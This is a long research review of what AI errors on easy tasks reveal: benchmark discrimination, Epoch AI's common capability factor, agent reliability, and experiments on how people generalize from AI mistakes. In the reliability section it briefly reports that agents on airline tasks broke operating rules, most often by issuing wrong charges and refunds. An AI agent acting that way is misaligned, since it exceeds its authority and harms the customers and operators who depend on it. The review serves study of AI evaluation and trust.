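People who design tests have a name for what the car wash question lacks. *Item discrimination* is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. In item response theory, a standard way of analyzing tests, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

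P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is the question's discrimination. Take one model whose ability is a unit above the question's difficulty and another whose ability is a unit below. If a is 2, they succeed 88% and 12% of the time, and a wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.14 in favor of the stronger model. If a is 0.2, they succeed 55% and 45% of the time, and the ratio is 0.82. Whether people find a question easy has no direct bearing on a.

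A large set of easy questions can still rank models reliably, even when no single question in it can. On 1,000 independent questions of the second sort, the stronger model would get about 550 right and the weaker one about 450, and chance would typically shift each total by only about 16.

SaliTrap, which Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, has 1,145 questions. Each asks for help with something impossible and includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 meters under water and preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. A model avoids the trap if it points out the impossibility and does not then give a plan that ignores it.

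Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 44.5% and GPT-5.4 41.2%. None of the other eight avoided more than 28%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. This ranking roughly follows the models' general capability, unlike the ranking on the car wash question alone.

Easy errors predict performance on hard tasks only roughly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap, fewer than its much older predecessor, DeepSeek-R1 (23.8%). Yet it was the only model that beat the human raters on the paired questions of Li and colleagues. The two tests seem to measure the same weakness but place the model near opposite ends. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because Li and colleagues had models choose between two options, while SaliTrap requires them to object to what the user wants. In a third of the SaliTrap questions,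 DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognized the problem and then helped anyway.

The percentages come from questions that Wu and colleagues selected to expose weaknesses. They write that the set is not meant to estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use. They had a strong reasoning model attempt each draft question, kept the natural-sounding ones it failed, and made the ones it passed harder to see through. They picked up to five versions of each scenario, favoring severe failures. Selecting questions this way can also lower the ranking of models that resemble the one used to choose them. Their statistical analysis estimates only the difficulty of each question and assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally well, so it cannot identify which do so best.

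Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge and fail because of poor elicitation. They retested four of the models on cases in which each had recognized the impossibility but complied. When they revealed the trap, or asked about the underlying fact without the story, each model got more than 90% of these cases right. That fits the success-failure asymmetry well, but the conclusion is broader than the evidence. DeepSeek-R1 recognized the problem and complied in 16% of the questions. In 60% it did the whole task without objecting, and the researchers did not retest those questions in this experiment. However, when they separately told two models to check first whether a request was feasible, both avoided substantially more traps across the full set.

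### A common factor behind benchmark scores

SaliTrap compares models on questions that people find easy. Whether its results predict performance on hard tasks depends on how strongly scores on different kinds of tests correlate. The research group Epoch AI has studied this across dozens of benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight, meaning that models that did well on one tended to do well on all. SimpleBench, a collection of trick questions about everyday situations on which ordinary people outscored the models of the time, had a weight of 0.27. That is about the same as the weight for a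 set of competition mathematics problems (0.28) and more than the weight for the research-level problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier (0.19).

This is the best evidence that easy errors predict performance on hard tasks, as long as there are enough of them. A model that fails more SimpleBench questions than its rivals will probably also solve fewer competition problems.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.68 means that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both tests about three times in four.

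Both results probably overstate the link at the frontier. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out, so a sample that includes old models shows high correlations even between tests that have little in common. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. Among the leading models of a single month, rank on one test may be a much weaker predictor of rank on another. In the component analysis, Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of models with similar results, which may make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

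Epoch AI uses the common factor to rate models on a single scale, its Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the underlying method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale, and describes it as similar in spirit to item response theory. To keep the scores stable, Epoch AI rates only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Even then, the uncertainty can be considerable. In one edition, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since results from several benchmarks can leave this much uncertainty, a single screenshot of an error can't settle much about a model's overall capability.

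#### Deep or contingent?

The common factor could exist for two reasons, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that makes a model better at one makes it better at the rest. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

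If the factor is deep, an easy error that persists in the best models is a symptom of a general weakness, but if the factor is contingent, the error may show only that no company has worked on that task.

Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent reading in a second, much smaller component. Models that score high on it do well at agent tasks and comparatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which matches what Anthropic was known to concentrate on. The component was only borderline statistically significant, and the weakness in mathematics did not last, since a year later Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. This improvement fits the contingent reading, in which a company can remove a weakness by working on it, but growth in a general ability could also explain it.

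The correlations are also limited because they only compare models with one another. A model that outperforms others on one task will probably outperform them on the next, but it could still do badly if every model is bad at that task. For example, all the models could read clocks worse than a ten-year-old even if their clock-reading ranking exactly matched their ranking in mathematics.

### The case that easy errors matter

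Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review is mostly about that gap. If a person can do long division, we can safely assume they can add. Tests designed for people rely on such connections between skills, and on nobody having memorized much of the internet. Neither assumption holds for language models. She argues that their odd mistakes indicate that whatever internal model of the world they have is unlike ours, so their successes on a test are a poor guide to how they will do on work the test did not cover. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people."

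In this argument, a silly error matters because it removes a reason for trust. Someone who hires an accountant assumes, without checking, that the accountant knows a refund reduces a customer's balance. One easy error by an AI system is enough to show why such assumptions have to be tested for AI.

But if a model's skill at one task is weak evidence of its skill at a similar one, then its failure to time a run is weak evidence of whether it can prove theorems. Mitchell's reasoning justifies distrusting a model in untested situations, but not a low estimate of what it can do where it has already succeeded. Her doubts about benchmarks, which are largely about leaked questions and shallow scoring, also apply poorly to the open problems that AI systems have solved since she wrote.

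*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024 by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, had already documented errors in unexpected places. The study found that models made fewer errors on questions that people found easier, but the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions on which a user could rely on them to be right. A press release from Universitat Politècnica de València, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, reports that co-author José Hernández-Orallo considered this mismatch with people's sense of difficulty one of the main concerns about reliability. The models are several generations old and their exact error rates no longer matter, but it is still worth asking whether a new model has any level of difficulty at which a user can stop checking its answers.

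Models may contain some of the information a user would need. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that models are bad at estimating a problem's difficulty when asked, but that researchers can recover a measure of difficulty from the models' internal activity. Pushing that activity toward "easy" made answers shorter and more accurate. These results come from mathematics problems and models such as the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so they suggest a possible solution rather than establish one.

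#### Reliability as a separate measurement

The most thorough recent evidence on Mitchell's side is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

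They wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. For each task they take p, the share of runs that succeeded, and compute

consistency = (2p − 1)²,

which they then average over all tasks. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that is 60% accurate because it always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while one with a 60% chance at every task scores (0.2)² = 0.04. Only the first has a safe subset of tasks that a company could give it. (With only five runs the measure flatters erratic agents somewhat. One that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2.)

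Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents handled crashed tools well but often did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, and they broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of approaching a task, so their runs differ.

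The reliability measures deliberately exclude gains in accuracy, so users may meet fewer failures even when reliability is flat. An agent that goes from 50% to 90% accuracy fails a fifth as often, whatever happens to its consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues also used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and newer models have come out since the study.

One objection is that reliability needs no separate attention, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it. In *New Paper*, a summary of the earlier preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also consider how they might be wrong, noting that a straight-line extension of the trend would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They think a straight line is the wrong model because they expect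 the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. This is plausible, but they present no data for it, and there have not yet been many agents above 99% on realistic tasks with which to test it.

### Peak performance, reliability and unsupervised use

Once a system has succeeded at a hard task, an error on an easy one is almost no evidence about its peak performance. For example, a proof that Lean has checked is still valid if the model that wrote it miscounts the letters in a word. The error does matter if the hard task includes the easy one. A model that misreads dials is a bad choice for monitoring a laboratory full of analog gauges, even if it is very good at mathematics. If the hard task has not yet been done, one easy error by the best model at its best settings is mild evidence of a limit. Poor scores on a large and varied set of easy questions are better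 evidence, because performance on different tasks shares a common factor.

Measuring reliability requires counting errors, and a viral clip does not provide a count. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests to time something. A 30% failure rate would produce 300,000 failures that someone could post, and a rate of one in 10,000 would still produce 100. A clip will almost certainly appear in either case, so the likelihood ratio between the two rates is close to 1, and the clip shows only that the failure rate is above zero. An error in one's own work is more informative because nobody selected it for being an error, and running a fixed set of tasks several times is better still.

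How much an error matters depends on who or what checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that help a person, who reviews the output before it takes effect, from agents whose output is final. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. For high-stakes autonomous work, Rabanser and colleagues ask for an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. Accuracy this high matters because small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent has to complete 100 steps and cannot correct its mistakes, it finishes without an error only 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and 90% of the time at 99.9%. Most refunds and bookings have nothing like a proof checker to catch the bad steps.

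At this standard, the asymmetry reverses, and a failure is stronger evidence than a success. If an agent is either 99.9% or 90% accurate, a success on one task chosen in advance has a likelihood ratio of 0.999 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 in favor of the higher accuracy, which barely changes the odds. A failure has a ratio of 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01, which cuts the odds a hundredfold. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A single easy error in a ten-task trial is therefore good reason to keep a person checking the agent's work, even if the same model has solved problems that no person could.

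## How people generalize from an AI error

A person who fails at an easy task will probably fail at harder ones of the same kind. Someone who sees ChatGPT fail at a stopwatch task may reason the same way about it, assuming that what is easy for people is also easy for AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this assumption, called *projection of human difficulty*.

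### One ability and one order of difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux start with how people judge one another. In their model, an observer assumes that each person has a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics and that each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Solving a hard task is the clearest sign of high ability, and failing an easy one is the clearest sign of low ability.

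The item response formula in the previous section has these properties. Take a strong test-taker one unit above average ability and a weak one a unit below. The easy question is two units below average difficulty, the hard one is two units above, and both have a discrimination of 1. An observer who at first thinks that a stranger is equally likely to be strong or weak should then conclude:

| The stranger... | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being strong |
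|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails the easy question | 5% | 27% | 0.18 | 15% |
| fails the hard question | 73% | 95% | 0.77 | 43% |
| solves the easy question | 95% | 73% | 1.3 | 57% |
| solves the hard question | 27% | 5% | 5.7 | 85% |

An observer's opinion of an AI changes a great deal when it fails an easy question or solves a hard one, but barely changes when it solves an easy question or fails a hard one.

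The observer then applies this reasoning to an AI system, and has to decide how hard each task is for it. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people use a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the observer knows what is hard for the AI, and inferences like those in the table are sound. If λ is 1, the observer judges difficulty entirely by what people find hard. An AI for which both questions are equally hard then looks weak if it happens to fail the one people find easy, and brilliant if it solves the one they find hard.

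The size of λ depends on how much the observer knows. Suppose someone starts by guessing that a task is about as hard for AI as for people, and then gets a rough impression of how hard it really is for AI. Combining the two in the best way gives

λ = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₕ²),

where σₛ² is the amount of noise in the impression and σₕ² measures how far the person thinks AI difficulty could lie from human difficulty. If the two are equal, λ is one half. Someone with almost no information about a system has a λ close to 1.

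On this account, projection can be a reasonable guess by someone who knows little about AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether to call it an error. How much it misleads people depends on the tasks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that language models made fewer errors on questions that people found easier, so how hard people find a question is often a partly useful guide to whether a model will answer it correctly.

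### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test whether people project human difficulty onto AI, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict the AI's performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults averaged 67% correct. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right and missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. That model is long out of date and its scores don't show how current systems perform, but the experiment is still useful because it measured what people expected.

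In December 2023, 911 participants each solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved them, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average estimate was 80%, almost exactly right. But they overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, expecting it to solve about 90% of them, and underestimated it on the hardest, expecting it to solve only 65%.

Another 222 participants made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. Their predictions fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. Much of the gap seems to come from a higher opinion of machines at mathematics, rather than from people projecting only halfway. Among the 10% of this group most optimistic about people, predictions fell almost exactly as steeply as those about ChatGPT.

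Dreyfuss and Raux then tested how a single observation changes expectations. About 800 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and revised their estimate. As the model predicts, solving a hard problem raised expectations more than solving an easy one, and failing an easy problem lowered them more than failing a hard one. Difficulty mattered more after a success: for each 10 points of human difficulty, the revision differed by 1.6 points after a success and by 0.8 after a failure. For the easy and hard problems in the experiment, that is a difference of about 13 percentage points between hard and easy successes, but only about 5 between easy and hard failures.

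People held errors on easy problems against ChatGPT slightly more than errors on hard ones. The design may have kept the effect small. Participants always made predictions about a hard problem, and some may have thought that an error on an easy one was barely relevant.

### Trusting too little and too much

Projection can also make people trust an AI too much. Suppose a firm finds that an AI system beats its staff at hard problems. If the firm assumes there is only one scale of ability, it will expect the AI to win at easy problems too and give it both kinds of task. If it had first seen the AI lose at easy problems, it would not use the AI at all. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, for a firm that projects fully, using the AI for only one of the two kinds of task is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. If the technology improves over time, such a firm adopts it too late and then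 uses it for too many tasks.

They tested this with 60 delegation decisions. For each problem, a participant chose either a random person or an AI to solve it, and then saw whether that solver had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of both kinds. At the end, participants picked a solver for ten more problems of each kind. Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from using people for everything.

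One group worked with an assistant called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with the same AI, labeled "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group. This suggests that a neutral description weakens projection.

The groups had only 59 and 58 members, so the difference in over-adoption comes to about 11 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box label, but people did not make the best choice more often. Many people in that sample had misjudged which problems other people found hard, so for the second sample the researchers labeled the two sets of problems "grade school" and "high school". The black box label also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but the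 difference in over-adoption remained when the researchers adjusted for that.

The most impressive results of 2026 could lead to the same kind of over-trust. Someone who hears that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis may assume that it can handle an airline refund, although agents still make mistakes with refunds. Someone who has seen only the timer clip may make the opposite mistake. Both rank the difficulty of tasks as they would for a human.

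### Unreasonable answers from a parenting chatbot

People also judge an AI by how human its mistakes look. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to one of a set of answers that people have checked, so it typically fails by giving a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on the best brand of baby food, but the first mistake is understandable, while no human adviser would make the second.

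The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which parents rated both answers equally useless but considered one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. They then showed 905 parents or expectant parents three helpful conversations followed by two failures. About half saw the reasonable failures and the rest saw the unreasonable ones.

Confidence in the chatbot's accuracy fell in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger after the unreasonable failures. Afterward, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the reasonable-failure group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the other group (about 6) used it.

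Dewey's overall accuracy was the same whichever failures a parent saw, and users rated most of its answers as very useful. But the parents could not have known that from five conversations. The experiment shows that a strange error reduces goodwill toward a product more than an ordinary one does, even when neither answer helps. Errors that no person would make are the funniest, so this probably applies to the clips that spread online.

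### The human generalization function

Mathematics is a single field, and the model assumes only one ability within it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined how far people generalize across fields. They use the term *human generalization function* for the rule that links an AI's answer to one question with people's expectations about another. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

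Participants estimated an unnamed language model's chance of answering a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore used each round of results to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 examples.

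Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see abilities in mathematics and physics as related, and abilities in mathematics and literature as mostly separate. A model's correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, was unlikely to affect how well people expected it to do arithmetic. This is evidence that not every silly error makes people dismiss AI in all areas.

When people generalized, they did so in predictable ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that had not, a small language model trained on the examples ranked them correctly 81% of the time. It predicted an average chance of a change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so errors had more influence than correct answers. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about color would probably change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but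 a correct answer would not. One participant who had lowered an estimate explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

#### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues point out that a model's results depend on which questions people give it. They imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, even though students learn that first. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic, while one who sees the second solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics.

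If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives its user 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and the second gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model does at least as well on any fixed test, but a third of its answers to the user are wrong. It is the worse choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models. Their score is higher when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful about answers that turn out wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, a small model, had the worst (0.466). When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 had the worst (0.379).

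That reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem. The gap is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The researchers estimated people's beliefs about these particular models with the small language model instead of asking people directly. Because the score weights wrong answers so heavily, it mostly measures how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong, and barely reflects how many it got wrong. People would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions each got wrong. GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to anticipate, but it made fewer of them, so the scores do not show that people would have been better off with Alpaca. The argument about calculus is sound, but the size of the effect in real use is unknown.

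In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues had participants judge answers without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each answer. The participants' expectations matched people's later answers better than they matched the AI's, as one would expect if participants were applying a rule learned from dealing with people.

#### Does experience help?

The evidence so far does not suggest that people project much less as they use AI more, but it comes from a different kind of task. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had people make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to expect the AI to choose as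 they had themselves. Those with more experience of AI did not predict its choices more accurately, and the researchers found no sign that they projected their own preferences much less.

These choices have no right answer, so the study does not show whether people learn from experience which tasks are hard for AI. A wrong sum gives a user much clearer feedback than an investment decision that merely differs from their own.

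### When easy errors made little difference

The best test so far of whether errors on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard tasks found no clear effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) preregistered the prediction that people would avoid a tool that failed at simple tasks. The 577 participants, all US adults, watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of three to seven boxes. The tool got one, three or five diagrams wrong, depending on the group, and its errors fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

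Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who cares only about the average payoff and expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time should bid $0.30.

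Seeing more errors lowered people's bids, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The kind of error mattered much less. People who had seen easy errors bid $0.23 on average and people who had seen hard errors bid $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Easy errors also did not lower bids more, relative to hard ones, when people saw several of them.

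Two other results matched the researchers' expectations. First, participants rated AI in general before and after the task, on questions such as whether it makes them more productive. Their ratings changed slightly less favorably after easy errors than after hard ones. The difference was 0.09 points and was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Second, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. This finding survived a correction for multiple comparisons, but Anthis and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, so it needs to be replicated.

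#### A pattern people expect and a pattern they can see

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing *alignment* from *clarity*. They define alignment as how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected, and clarity as how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A pocket calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, since it excels at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, yet people use it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does.

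In the experiment, the errors were unexpected but easy to see. The diagrams appeared in order, from simple to complex or the reverse, and all the errors came at one end. Participants also got a summary before they bid. Attentive participants could learn that the tool failed on small diagrams and handled large ones well. If people care about how clear the pattern of errors is, errors on simple diagrams need not put them off.

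This explanation came after the result, and the experiment did not vary how clear the error pattern was. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which some participants see errors that are random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect a hidden pattern to reduce use more than an unexpected one. If they are right, this matters for people who watch viral clips of AI errors, because one clip doesn't show the range of cases in which the error occurs.

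### Reconciling the experiments

The two sets of results differ less than they appear to. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. With a $0.50 reward, a 5-point difference in the expected chance of success is worth 2.5 cents. The margin of error in the bidding experiment runs from about one cent in favor of easy errors to three cents against them, so Anthis and colleagues could have missed an effect as large as the one Dreyfuss and Raux found.

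Bids were also an insensitive measure of what participants expected. Participants who saw one error had watched the tool succeed 90% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw five. If they cared only about the average payoff, their bids implied expected success rates of 54% and 42%, a difference of 12 points rather than 40. They may have been cautious with money or unsure that they could write good instructions for the tool, and either would make a small effect harder to find.

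The average bid also may not show what people learned, because the new diagrams included easy, medium and hard ones. Someone who had noticed that the tool failed at simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones, and someone who had seen the opposite pattern could do the reverse. Both could have the same average bid.

"Easy" also meant different things for the mathematics problems and the diagrams. In the mathematics experiment, about 9% of adults failed the easy problems and about 77% failed the hard ones that participants saw ChatGPT get wrong. A three-box diagram is quicker to draw than a seven-box one, but most adults could draw either, so an error on the smaller one may not have seemed especially damning.

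Participants may have known more about AI by the time of the newer study. In 2023, many people had little idea that a chatbot could write an essay and still miscount letters. The effect appeared among people who rarely follow AI but not among those who follow it regularly, which fits this explanation. However, nobody has run the same experiment in both periods, and the subgroup result is too tentative to confirm it.

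### Algorithm aversion

In a 2015 study of forecasting, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the human alternative. People more readily forgive a human forecaster for a similar mistake.

Algorithm aversion is about whether people give an error more weight when a machine makes it, whereas projection of human difficulty is about which of the machine's errors they give the most weight. A person could show either one without the other.

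Later results are mixed. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, conclude from a review of this work that many studies have replicated the original pattern. But people sometimes prefer algorithms for tasks they see as objective, and they use an algorithm considerably more when they can adjust its output. Other researchers have documented *algorithm appreciation*, where people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, and *automation bias*, where they follow a machine even when it is wrong. Anthis and colleagues add that most of this evidence comes from tools that give a single number or a choice between two options. It may not apply to a chatbot, which answers in paragraphs that depend on how the user phrases the request.

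### Spillover between tasks and systems

A viral error can affect what people think about AI and mathematics only if it influences their judgment of a different task, and often of a different system. Erlei and colleagues tested the influence on a different task with 611 people who played farmers. Participants used readings of sunshine, temperature and wind to predict how much water two invented crops would need. They got a helpful hint for one crop, which made it fairly easy. They had to work out the other without one and did worse at it. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI.

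Participants had already seen the AI's record on both crops, including 20 example rounds. In some groups the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, and in others it made large systematic errors on one of them. Its accuracy on the other crop stayed the same, so the errors gave people no good reason to change how they handled that crop. The researchers ran the experiment once with small, constant randomness in the crops' needs and once with rare, large surprises. The table shows how often people delegated the crop on which the AI was still as good as possible:

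| AI's systematic errors | Crop delegated | Constant randomness: without → with errors | Rare surprises: without → with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the hard crop | Easy crop | 46% → 35% | 52% → 41% |
| On the easy crop | Hard crop | 78% → 73% (not significant) | 71% → 82% |

Errors on the hard crop also made people less likely to delegate the easy one. Errors on the easy crop, which most closely match those in viral clips, did not significantly reduce delegation of the hard crop, and when surprises were rare, delegation rose. The researchers had not expected this increase, and it could be due to chance. A plausible reason for the overall pattern is that people had a workable rule for the easy crop and could manage without the AI there, but had little confidence in themselves on the hard crop.

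Participants' ratings of the AI did not always match how they used it. In the condition where participants delegated the hard crop more often, they still rated the AI as less reliable and less trustworthy overall than did participants whose AI made no systematic errors. Similarly, someone may laugh at the timer clip, say that AI is useless, and still ask ChatGPT to explain a contract.

Two of the same researchers later helped run an experiment with tasks closer to chatbot use. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. People who finished one task believing that the assistant was 10 points more accurate started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points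 higher. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribed. When people revise slowly, an early error affects their judgment for longer, which is a form of anchoring.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That is right for their simulation, where they set each accuracy separately, but too strict for real systems. Epoch AI found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so someone using a new chatbot should let its grammar partly inform what they expect from it on other tasks. Whether carrying over 3 or 4 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely the two tasks are related.

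People also generalize from one system to others. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one badly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In a study by Manoli and colleagues, people who had watched one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI in general. They generalized less when the wrongdoer was human.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung reported a similar contrast for government services in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). People who learned that one AI system had failed, for example in allocating benefits, expected another to fail too. They generalized less from one official's failure to another's. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. That belief has some basis, since models from different companies make some of the same mistakes, such as misreading clocks or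 telling people to walk to the car wash to get their car washed. But it is unreliable for comparing an aging voice model without a timer to the best model at its highest setting.

These experiments measured trust, use, or expectations about systems that people had just seen or might soon use. None measured beliefs about what the most capable AI systems can do now or will do in five years. The general questions in the diagram experiment come closest, and the effect on those answers was tiny. A direct test would show some participants a consumer product's error on an easy task and others an ordinary success. Both groups would then estimate the chance that the best existing system can solve a specified hard problem, and predict the year in which AI will solve a hard problem that is still open.

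## How memorable errors and first impressions shape estimates

In the experiments with diagrams and crops, participants saw an AI tool's track record before they judged the tool. People who follow AI through social media never see such a record, so they have to estimate how often chatbots produce nonsense from the examples they remember and what they already believed. Psychologists have studied both habits since the 1970s, mostly in settings that didn't involve AI, and the evidence is more mixed than textbooks suggest.

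### Estimating frequency from memory

*Availability* means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) considered this a generally useful rule, since people usually recall common things more easily than rare ones. The rule fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

In one experiment, people listened to a list with the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When 99 of the listeners judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered. Their lists had, on average, 12.3 famous names but only 8.4 of the others, although the famous names were in the minority.

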